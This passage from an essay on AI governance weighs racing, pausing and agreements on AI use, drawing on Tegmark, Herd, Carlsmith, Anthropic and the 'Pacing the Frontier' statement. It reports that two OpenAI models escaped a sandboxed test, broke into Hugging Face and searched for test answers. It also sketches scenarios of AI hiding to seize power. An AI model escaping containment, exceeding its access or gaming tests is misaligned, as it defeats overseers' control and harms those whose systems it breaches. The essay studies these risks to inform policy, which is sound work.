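The physicist Max Tegmark, whose group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, replied in 2024 that this control would not arrive in time. He distinguished an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which everybody loses if anyone finishes. He considered the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, a suicide race because developers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He argued that if the West adopted the entente strategy, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would cut corners. Tegmark challenged anyone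 who disagreed to publish a plan for control. He said that any company claiming to have a secret plan would be lying, because a company that had one would have reason to publish it, since it would want the winner's AI to be under control even if it lost the race.

He proposed instead that each government, for its own protection, ban AI whose makers cannot show that it is controllable, much as regulators ban unsafe aircraft and medicines. Once the United States and China had both done this at home, they would share an interest in extending the ban to everyone else. This is an agreement on restraint, so it does not need controllable AGI first.

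Some of Tegmark's readers were more afraid of permanent dictatorship than of losing control. One reader showed how the two fears are connected:

P(permanent dictatorship) = P(permanent dictatorship | control) × P(control)

Two people might both think that permanent dictatorship is 60% likely if humans keep control of AI, whether that means all humans or only a few. One puts the chance of keeping control at 90% and the other at 20%. The first faces a 54% chance of dictatorship and cares a great deal about who wins the race. The second faces a 12% chance of dictatorship and an 80% chance of losing control, and wants nobody to finish it. They could share the same politics and fear of tyrants, and disagree only about the prospects for alignment. Tegmark answered that even the first person has no good reason to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. Both countries could keep developing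 weaker, controllable systems, and neither would have an incentive to try to conquer the other.

The evidence from late 2026 favours Tegmark on timing, though it does not prove him right. Amodei himself writes that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is likely if current trends continue for just another year or two, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may follow soon after. Lindsey's account of alignment training suggests that the problem is far from solved.

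Amodei's 2026 essay keeps the coalition but no longer lists scaling quickly among its aims. Members would still share chips and deny them to adversaries, and they would use AI to defend one another. They would also coordinate the testing of new models, including for loss of control, and this testing could slow their own companies down. (Amodei also supports a coordinated slowdown, discussed in the next section.) Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and keep safeguards against it. So allies would make promises about the use of AI now, before anyone has solved alignment, and rivals could join later if they met the same standards.

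Rivals that stay out of the coalition still face almost as harsh a prospect as before. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He would like the whole world to join eventually, but if that is impossible, he wants democracies to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remain repressive. A government that expects such treatment may doubt that it is safe to wait for the coalition's offer.

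### Publishing alignment methods and keeping capabilities private

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes a way to spread safety without first winning a race or signing a treaty. States would keep private whatever makes their systems more powerful, but publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and tests, in enough detail for others to reproduce them. If the United States found a better way to detect deceptive answers, for example, publishing it would make its adversaries' AI safer too, while the United States kept its lead in capability. The post argues that the gain in safety would far outweigh the small loss of lead time. The proposal assumes that secretive agencies would not cooperate willingly, so legislatures would compel them to and international inspectors would check that they complied.

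Researchers already publish some methods of this kind. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For problems that people can already measure, the alignment tax may be becoming very small. The work does not cover failures that people cannot reliably detect, which most worry researchers such as Hubinger.

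The formula from Jensen and colleagues in the first section shows what publication might do. A good published method raises A, which measures how well computing power turns into safety, for everyone who uses it. If A doubles, a careful developer whose odds of avoiding disaster were 20 to 1 now has odds of 40 to 1, so its chance of disaster falls from about 5% to 2.4%. A reckless developer's odds of 2 to 1 also double, and its chance of disaster falls from 33% to 20%. Most of the reduction in risk comes from the reckless developer, which is a strong reason to publish.

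But the reckless developer doesn't have to use the improvement to make its system safer. If θ is 1, it can double the system's performance and keep its odds at 2 to 1. The risk of an accident is then as high as before, and the careful developer faces a rival with a system twice as good. The post's claim that publication "costs nothing strategically" is true only if rivals don't change their plans. For methods that improve both capability and alignment, the post suggests removing the details that help capability and accepting a small loss where that is impossible. This would not solve the problem, because a method with no direct effect on capability can still make a more powerful system less risky to build.

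The proposal is weakest on authoritarian states. The post says alignment methods do not help anyone win wars, but it also warns that AI could free dictators from depending on human enforcers, who have families and moral limits. A dictator can replace police with machines only if the machines obey him, so publishing reliable ways to make AI obedient would help him.

This is a reason to distinguish alignment methods by what they do. Tests, red-teaming results (records of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and tools for spotting deception would give rivals the shared evidence they need to reach an agreement. They might also frighten a reckless developer into slowing down. Techniques for making a powerful system reliably obedient are riskier, since they clearly help only if the rival would have deployed its system anyway.

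## The case for tying the two together step by step

In 2024 the alignment researcher Seth Herd thought people could probably make the first powerful AI systems obey orders, but he was no longer sure he wanted to help. He feared that most people would die even if the technical work succeeded, and he wanted to understand the likely consequences better before continuing. He looked for a way to avoid that outcome and arrived at a plan that alternates between alignment and agreement. People would first build obedient AI, then agree to stop it from spreading, and then, protected by that agreement, build AI with good values of its own.

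### From obedient AI to a first strike

Herd's scenario begins with AI that follows instructions, because the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone else's. Such AI also seems easier to build than AI with good values, and its makers can correct it if they get something slightly wrong. Even if this technical argument is weak, Herd expects the people in charge to use it as an excuse.

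The owners of the first such AI then fail to stop anyone else from building one. Herd expects AI to improve fairly gradually, so the early systems could not do anything as decisive as melting every rival's chips. Their owners would have to hack into other projects to sabotage them, then watch the whole world for new ones. A company's managers might not dare to do this. A government might, but its attempt would be more likely to start a nuclear war.

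So obedient AI spreads, including AI that can improve itself. Eventually some owner tells an AI to hide, build its own factories and invent weapons until it can take over. Anyone who sees this coming has a reason to attack first. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, with a growing number of players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others, although all would do better by cooperating.

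One reader thought the scenario contradicted itself. If whoever attacks first wins, the first owner could shut down everyone else, which Herd says would be too difficult. If the first owner can't do it, a later attacker shouldn't be able to either. But AI keeps improving in Herd's scenario, so a takeover that is too difficult one year may be easy a few years later. Without that improvement, the objection would be decisive. Another reader added that leaders who are reluctant to order a bloody intervention may delay it until it would be even bloodier.

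Another reader doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biotechnology. Herd answers that setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than preventing every explosion. He also doubts that the threat of retaliation would deter an attacker whose AI could keep him and his friends alive and help them rebuild. Both he and the reader are guessing about weapons nobody has invented, and much of the scenario depends on who is right.

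The most hopeful reply was that every AI's owner would have superhuman advice. If a fight for control would obviously end in disaster, each AI could warn its owner and perhaps suggest a bargain that no human had thought of. That would help leaders who were about to blunder into a war, but it wouldn't stop a leader who listened to the warning and attacked anyway, since his AI would still obey him.

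None of the suggestions satisfied Herd, but he concluded that people could survive for a time if only a handful of governments controlled superintelligent AI. He hopes that leaders will grasp the danger once they have talked with a machine smarter than they are. They would then declare a worldwide moratorium on building and spreading such systems, enforce it with the AI they already had, and share the benefits widely enough to persuade other governments to join. The deal would have to come after controllable AI exists but before many people have it, and nobody knows how long that interval will be.

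### Obedience as a stepping stone

Herd's moratorium would leave a few people in charge of everyone else, and he expects that a malevolent person would eventually become one of them. He therefore treats intent alignment as a step toward value alignment, in which AI acts on something close to common human preferences no matter who owns it.

Starting with obedience is safer because it lets people correct mistakes. Suppose an AI decides that eliminating people would be a good way to cure cancer. If it follows instructions and is too weak to act at once, someone can ask about its plan and tell it to stop. Once an obedient AI had become far more intelligent than people, its owners would tell it to work out how to build an AI with good values. Herd distinguishes this from using AI as a research assistant, because the AI would do the whole job.

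The plan then requires the owners to give up control when they have more of it than anyone in history. Nay's point about owners who resist any loss of power applies here, and Herd has no real answer except the hope that decent people gain control first. A commitment to the handover would be easier to obtain as part of the moratorium, or earlier, before anyone knew who would be in charge.

One of Herd's readers pointed out that someone might seize permanent control before the second stage began. Herd agreed that the plan depends on limiting the spread of powerful AI, and that this would probably require a ban on open-source systems at some point, backed by force if necessary. He does not think the plan is a great one. He writes that in an easier world, people would shut everything down until they were ready to proceed wisely.

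### A condition at every level

Herd's moratorium begins only once obedient AI exists. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) that restraint could start much earlier. He works at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. He reasons that alignment takes time, and that if developers don't have enough of it at some stage, the next systems they build could destroy humanity. Anyone who accepts that this might happen but rules out slowing down is planning to die in those cases.

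Carlsmith wants restraint to apply at each new level of capability, rather than in one long pause in which researchers solve alignment before racing resumes. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before moving up, and the people running the scheme would consider the downsides of further delay each time. He calls permission to continue "green-lighting", and he thinks a scheme with no plan for it would attract less support.

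Delaying superintelligence leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, waiting another year is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one cares more about humanity's future or about people alive now. Carlsmith thinks research could easily achieve a reduction that large in each of the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

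He also suggests that the AI race, commonly described as a prisoner's dilemma, may be closer to a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, hunters who trust each other can catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects the others to leave does better to chase a hare. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between what the two countries want.

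How much would you have to dislike the rival's world before rushing made sense? Count extinction as 0, a world led by your country as 1 and a world led by the rival as v, and put the compromise halfway between the last two. If the rival holds back, the average results are:

rush: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

wait: 0.9 × (1 + v)/2

If the rival is patient, your country should wait whenever v, the value it places on the rival's world relative to its own, is above about 0.11. This means it should wait even if it thinks the rival's world would be only an eighth as good as its own. If the rival is rushing, your country should rush too, so each country's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do.

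Now suppose alignment has almost succeeded, and the chance of extinction is 5% if anybody rushes and 2% if both wait. Rushing against a rival that waits gives 0.95, and waiting gives 0.98 × (1 + v)/2. Waiting is now better only if v is above about 0.94, so your country would have to consider the rival's victory almost as good as its own. The two would still do slightly better by waiting together than by racing on equal terms, but each now gains by rushing whatever the other does, so progress in alignment has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

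If a scheme makes only technical safeguards a condition of the next step, developers can meet that condition once AI is controllable and carry on, even though nobody has agreed what they may do with the AI. The scheme can keep restraining them only if its conditions also cover use and power.

### Why restraint between rivals is hard

A developer that is ahead of its competitors can slow down by itself, but only until they catch up. Carlsmith is more hopeful about governments that regulate their own companies. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise check each company's safety case (its detailed argument that a system is safe) without controlling any AI.

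Between hostile states, a slowdown would probably rely on limiting computing power, because the best chips come from a few suppliers and fill large, conspicuous buildings. But people also keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A secret project with a fraction f of the leader's computing power would then catch up with a leader who had stopped after

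t = 8 × log₂(1/f) months

That is about 27 months for a project with a tenth of the computing power and 53 months for one with a hundredth. A pause might slow this progress, because researchers need chips for experiments, but AI that does research might speed it up. Inspectors would find it hard to detect such work, and the surveillance needed to rule it out would be frightening in itself. He therefore thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but doubts it could do so for decades.

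If the United States needed an international body's permission to continue AI development, it might have to reveal its most valuable methods to convince that body that its next system was safe. Staff could then pass those methods to China, which would speed up any secret Chinese project. If the countries instead shared everything, the leader would lose its lead. Merging their work into a single project might give whoever controlled it enormous power. Carlsmith's main worries about restraint include this concentration of power and the danger that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states.

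He also notes that a country with no fear of misaligned AI might still join, to stop a rival from trying to seize military supremacy. That motive would remain even if alignment were solved, so it seems a better basis for an agreement on use than fear of misalignment. He still rejects the advice to drop alignment research and campaign only for a ban, because he sees plausible futures, with and without a slowdown, in which that research makes a difference.

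### Anthropic's offer to slow down

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors. By May 2026, Claude, the company's AI, was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. Anthropic also regularly tests how much Claude can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude's average speedup rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. People still chose most of the problems, and Favaro and Clark do not regard full self-improvement as inevitable.

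Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. The time gained would allow alignment research and "societal structures" to catch up. They say a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to judge both, but they leave all three open. They also admit that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer that cheated could take the lead.

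Critics doubted that the offer was sincere. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Anthropic's chief executive wanted to keep going at full speed, and gave a slowdown "zero chance". The company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business's *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*, accused it of promoting an option it did not plan to take. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the publicity, but that does not settle whether it would keep its word. The offer's bigger weakness is that it has no trigger, so nobody can say when the company would have broken its promise.

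"Societal structures" might include rules about what governments and companies may do with AI, but the offer does not make such rules a condition for resuming. Amodei proposes some in his 2026 essay, including limits on autonomous weapons. The outside tests he wants for powerful models would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. A model could pass all of these tests even if its owner had not promised not to attack a rival. Amodei has therefore proposed both parts of a step-by-step scheme without making one depend on the other.

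### What the July statement asks for

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Many senior people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. But the early signatories made up only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory, according to a tally in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

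The statement came soon after an alarming failure at OpenAI. As Nolan recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), two of the company's models escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test they were taking.

The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they do not say what would trigger a slowdown or which countries must take part. They would use the time gained to deal with emerging risks, improve security and strengthen oversight.

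"Pacing" can mean several things. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability appears in a given jurisdiction. Dean Ball of OpenAI means a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi discusses options for the United States that include a minimum share of computing power for safety work and a requirement to submit safety cases. A developer with controllable AI could meet both of these technical conditions.

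Some signatories worried about the concentration of power as well as the speed of AI development. In comments that akrolsmir copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warns that many proposed slowdowns would put AI under the control of a few people. He signed because he thinks a mechanism invented during a crisis would probably be a bad one. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI fears that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced systems into private use by a select few. The statement mentions neither danger. Its phrase "strengthen oversight" could cover an agreement on the use of AI, but it could equally mean better monitoring of a model during training.

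### The dispute over the statement

The newsletter The AI Daily Brief lists the main complaints: that the companies wanted regulation to protect them from competitors or were showing off their virtue, that they were naive about China, and that they were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves.

In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, answers the first charge by saying that every signatory he knows is sincere. That is a fair reply to an accusation of bad faith, but sincere people can still write rules that suit their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording. The companies' influence will matter much more when somebody drafts actual rules.

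The statement's defenders differ on when to involve China. Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, since other countries would follow them. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond would start with an agreement among American companies and a narrow exemption from competition law, and leave China until later. Hammond's plan is easier to start, but it would do little about a race between the two countries. One of thezvi's readers doubted that the statement would change US policy, because the government did not want to give international bodies control over an important military technology.

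The complaint that companies could simply stop is the hardest to dismiss. The usual reply is that a company that stops alone hands the lead to a less cautious one. But the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the situation has become so dangerous that nobody should be making frontier AI more capable, and that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to do the same. He argues that this is not a prisoner's dilemma. His reasoning fits a stag hunt instead, and it depends on the danger being large and obvious to the other companies. thezvi did not yet agree with Irving but had become less sure after the Hugging Face attack. He also reported that OpenAI was deliberately slowing its development, so a company can do at least something alone.

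In August Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar complaint, quoting the companies' promises. OpenAI, for example, had said in 2025 that it would halt development if its AI reached a "critical" level before strong safeguards were in place. Sanders argued that this moment had come. Such promises already tie progress to safeguards, and the dispute shows that their effect depends heavily on who decides whether a company has met the condition for halting.

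Other opponents saw any joint control over AI as a step towards international tyranny. Hammond replied that liberalism began when people accepted a higher power to keep them from killing one another, and that uncontrolled acceleration could also concentrate power. This is a good reply to people who think doing nothing would protect liberty. But liberal states also developed limits on that higher power, and the statement doesn't propose any.

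Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence, complained that the statement was too weak. He thought security measures would be futile against an AI that was rapidly improving itself, and he would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. He still called the statement progress. thezvi mostly preferred Soares's wording but thought the word "stop" would have led many people not to sign. The vague wording thus helped bring rival companies together, but it also let them avoid questions they might disagree on, including who would control the systems they eventually built.

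There is still good reason to prepare before settling those questions. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how events and changes in AI development could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later. Tools for checking activity in a data centre could also help enforce a later agreement about use, although knowing that a rival has trained a powerful system is not the same as knowing how the rival uses it.

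### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once wrote with their colleague Ilya Sutskever in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require something like worldwide surveillance, and that even this might fail. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

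The limits OpenAI wants on AI's intelligence would rise over time, and every frontier laboratory would have to accept them. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that a company would need safeguards in place before each step up. Companies would therefore have to hold back at each new threshold and would use the time to show that their safeguards work. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

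In a passage that Faisal quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), they warn that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. They would therefore not lift every limit as soon as alignment is solved, but would relax the limits as confidence in alignment and security grows and as people themselves become more capable.

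Such a ceiling would also limit the power that any one owner could get from AI. But it would not restrain what owners do with AI below the ceiling, which might already be enough for the two developers in the opening case to break into each other's networks. Altman and Brockman credit competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. Competition may do that among companies selling services, but in Herd's scenario it also makes rival states want to strike first.

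Any limit on AI capability needs a measure, and one number may not be enough. Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to treat capability as a single scale. A narrow system, or one that acts less on its own, might bring many of the same benefits without the usual worry that it will seek power. A single limit could hold back such a system along with the dangerous ones.

Even a perfect measure of capability would show only how powerful a system was, not whether its owner intended to use it against somebody.

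### Adding promises about use

A commitment about use looks different from these limits. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Their aim is to make America safer, since adversaries who fear such a threat might attack before the AI is ready. This reason for restraint would remain if alignment succeeded, and might become stronger, because controllable AI would be a more effective weapon.

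Governments could make a commitment of this kind a condition for moving to the next level of capability, alongside the technical safeguards. At each step, the promises and some way of checking them would have to be in place before the new capability, because a government can withdraw a promise, but its rivals cannot make it forget how to build a system it has already built.

It also makes more sense to tie access to more powerful systems to the promises than to hold back alignment research. Governments can sometimes see and restrict large training runs, but an alignment method may be a few pages of text that anyone can copy. If they delayed alignment research until rivals had signed, they might lose the safety benefit without stopping the method from spreading. Rivals would still need to settle the terms early, because on the earlier figures each step towards safe AI makes it more tempting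 to go ahead without an agreement.

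## The case that no such order can be imposed

Putting agreements first, or advancing agreements and alignment in steps, requires someone who can hold one back until the other is ready. Critics doubt that any person or body can do this. Some think technology follows its own course whatever people want. Others argue that alignment and capability research are too intertwined for anyone to hold back only one. A third objection is that alignment researchers, companies and diplomats do different jobs for different employers, so pausing one group doesn't speed up another.

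### Whether technology sets its own order

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize to automate the whole economy, take the most extreme position in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anybody chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, and think people who put barriers in its way can only delay it.

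Their main evidence is that several people often invent the same thing at once. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. For AI, the three founders infer from chip sales that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

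This is good evidence that one inventor who abstains changes little, since without Bell the world would still have had Gray's telephone. It is much weaker evidence about the order of alignment and agreements. Telescopes cannot exist without lenses, but a treaty on the use of AI and a method for making AI obedient can each exist without the other. Which comes first is a matter of timing, and Barnett and colleagues accept that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible and that people can choose whether to hasten automation. A supporter of early agreements might need a delay of only a few years.

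Those who think no order can be imposed would argue that even delaying a technology is difficult when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. The United States could nearly give up nuclear power because coal and gas did much the same job, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years.

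In all of these failures, governments were trying to stop the spread of something that already existed. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation. Inventors need capital, educated colleagues and the prospect of profit, which only a few countries supply in abundance. Imitators can start from existing designs. Rules for the few companies at the frontier might therefore work where export bans did not, but only until those companies have built what others want to copy.

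Luke Drago, the signatory of the July statement who feared that slowdowns would put AI in a few hands, replies to Mechanize point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He complains that Mechanize's founders first claim that technologies appear as soon as conditions allow, then retreat to claiming this only of technologies with a decisive advantage. The narrower claim is hard to test, because they can always say that any technology people didn't build offered no decisive advantage.

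Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts, which Drago takes as proof that societies choose how to use technology. They also had no horses or oxen, though he thinks handcarts would still have been useful. Renewable energy is a stronger counterexample. Governments and investors paid for it long before it could compete with coal, and now it can. That took decades, and the climate warmed slowly enough to allow it, but Drago himself warns that AI may leave less time.

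*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* makes the more general criticism that Mechanize treats people's ability to act together as fixed. Kulveit admits that humanity is not very coordinated now but thinks it is becoming more so. This may be true over a century, but it is little help to somebody who needs an agreement in the next few years.

### Human cloning and mirror life

Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. They reply that a country that cloned people would wait decades, if not centuries, for any competitive advantage, and that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation.

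Scientists have been able to clone human embryos since about 2013. Yet Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, knew of no cloned baby and of nobody who had announced a plan to make one. Law explains only part of this. Futurism reports that 46 countries ban all human cloning and another 32 ban cloning to produce a child, so many others still allow it. There is no binding global treaty either. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, describes four years of argument at the United Nations, in which some states refused to ban cloning babies without also banning cloning embryos for research. The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

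Few people seem to have wanted cloned babies enough to accept what making them would involve. Researchers used 417 eggs and 63 surrogate mothers to get six pregnancies and two cloned macaques. Greely adds that rival techniques have cast doubt on the value of cloned embryos as a source of stem cells. Companies, by contrast, badly want more powerful AI and can sell an improvement as soon as they have it.

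Mirror life resembles AI more closely, because the feared harm is catastrophic and nobody can be sure of it in advance. Mirror bacteria might escape immune systems as well as the viruses and amoebae that keep natural bacteria in check. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against creating them, including some who had spent years working towards it. A few months later, members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research with that goal had stopped. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, still knew of no group building mirror organisms in July 2026. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

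Scientists in rival countries gave up the goal of making mirror bacteria before any treaty required it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can steer technology. But they gave up very little. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from JCVI, an American institute whose scientists joined the warning, calls the path to mirror bacteria "not inevitable" for reasons that do not apply to AI. The interest is academic, the institute can think of no beneficial use, and success would take heavy investment over a decade or more. *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes the work as a minor subfield with little funding.

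The question of mirror life also remains open. Ireland reports that the UN's scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make it is growing, because laboratories have already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. In November, Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) were still explaining the basic facts to governments in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. Biologists want to keep making mirror molecules, which could become longer-lasting drugs, and nobody has settled where useful chemistry ends and a step towards an organism begins. People who try to separate alignment from capability have much the same difficulty.

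Geoengineering would be the best comparison if money were the main obstacle. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of deliberately cooling the planet at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and lists it as a temptation that people have so far resisted. But a country that cools the planet also cools it for its rivals, so it gains no lead over them. These cases show that people do not build everything they can, but none involves a technology that a rival could quickly turn against those who held back, which is the case Barnett and colleagues care about most.

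### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Even if people can delay a technology, they may not be able to advance or delay alignment separately from the rest of AI. Nielsen argues that alignment work speeds up AI, using the standard example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. This teaches it a great deal, but a model that only predicts text has no particular reason to be helpful or polite. Developers could write rules for good answers, but nobody knows how to write down everything that makes an answer good. With RLHF they ask people to compare answers instead. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. After many such choices, the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts what people would pick:

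P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If they are equal, the reward model predicts an even split. If A scores two points more than B, it predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

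The method works for vague goals because people only have to recognise a good answer. However, the model learns to produce whatever people rate highly, including wrong answers that look right.

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017 to work on it. He saw it as a first step towards methods in which AI systems would help people judge work too difficult to judge alone. Geoffrey Irving, who now thinks nobody should be making frontier AI more capable, started the team that in 2019 finished OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Two months later the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and analysts at the bank UBS could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

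### Whether it did more harm than good

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) judged that early work on RLHF had done more good than harm. He thought researchers had to build the simple solution before they could study where it fails, and that few outsiders would listen to warnings about the flaws of a method nobody had tried. He also thought the harm was small, because companies would have adopted RLHF eventually and training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

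He also objected more broadly to slowing AI by leaving it worse at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes will hurt more and voters will resist new ones. He argued that slowing AI this way would also hide how capable the models already were, making progress more abrupt once people found out. One reader replied that it would be better still if everyone then decided not to rush, and that better AI helps reckless people as well as alignment researchers.

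The main dispute was over how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Another reader credited RLHF with most of it because he saw no other substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he estimated that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano thought it mattered more that anyone could easily use ChatGPT and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

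Each side offered a comparison, but neither isolates the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen evidence of only modest improvement between them, but the two may also have differed in their other training data. His critic pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's ill-behaved chatbot, as an example of what happens without RLHF. That relied on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and another reader thought the company had simply trained it badly.

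Christiano and the critic were closer in their estimates of the damage than their arguments suggest. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted for only one year. He put the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic put it at eight to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI.

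Both sets of figures are guesses, but even the higher one is less than four months, a short time to negotiate an agreement between rival states. The critic was more worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, an effect the figures don't measure well and one he thought would make regulation much harder. Another reader thought regulation might become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, and a public startled by AI might demand such rules. So even in the best-documented case of alignment work helping a product, it is unclear whether the result made agreements harder or easier to reach.

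One reader argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had either made no difference, because companies would have developed the method anyway, or done harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair reply, but the companies also got the method sooner, so his defence depends on alignment researchers having made better use of the extra time than the companies did.

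### Alignment research that nobody would buy

RLHF may be unusually hard to separate from capability work, because it fixes faults that customers see at once. Alignment researchers could leave such faults to the companies and study failures that do not show up in a product. Christiano's list of promising work includes preparing for rare but very costly failures, and supervising tasks whose results people cannot easily judge. He also wants researchers to create small, contained examples of the behaviour they fear, such as a model that cooperates until it has a chance to seize its reward.

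Some of this work has more commercial value than the rest. A company that can judge difficult work reliably can also train a better AI programmer. Another of Christiano's readers also objected to the contained examples, arguing that a realistic copy of a dangerous system would need some of the same abilities, so building it could advance capability. Tests that detect deception and demonstrations of failure in existing models probably add the least to a product's usefulness, because they can show a developer that something is wrong without improving the product. Even these can help sell a system by reassuring nervous customers, so they are not entirely free of commercial value.

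If alignment researchers withheld their work until governments reached agreements, the effect would depend on which work they withheld. Nielsen observes that there are always plenty of people willing to do what the owners of capital want. If he is right, a researcher who refuses to make a chatbot more obliging will soon be replaced, and the chatbot will arrive at about the same time. A researcher who stops looking for hidden deception is less likely to be replaced, but her absence won't delay the chatbot much either, so withholding that work mainly makes AI less safe.

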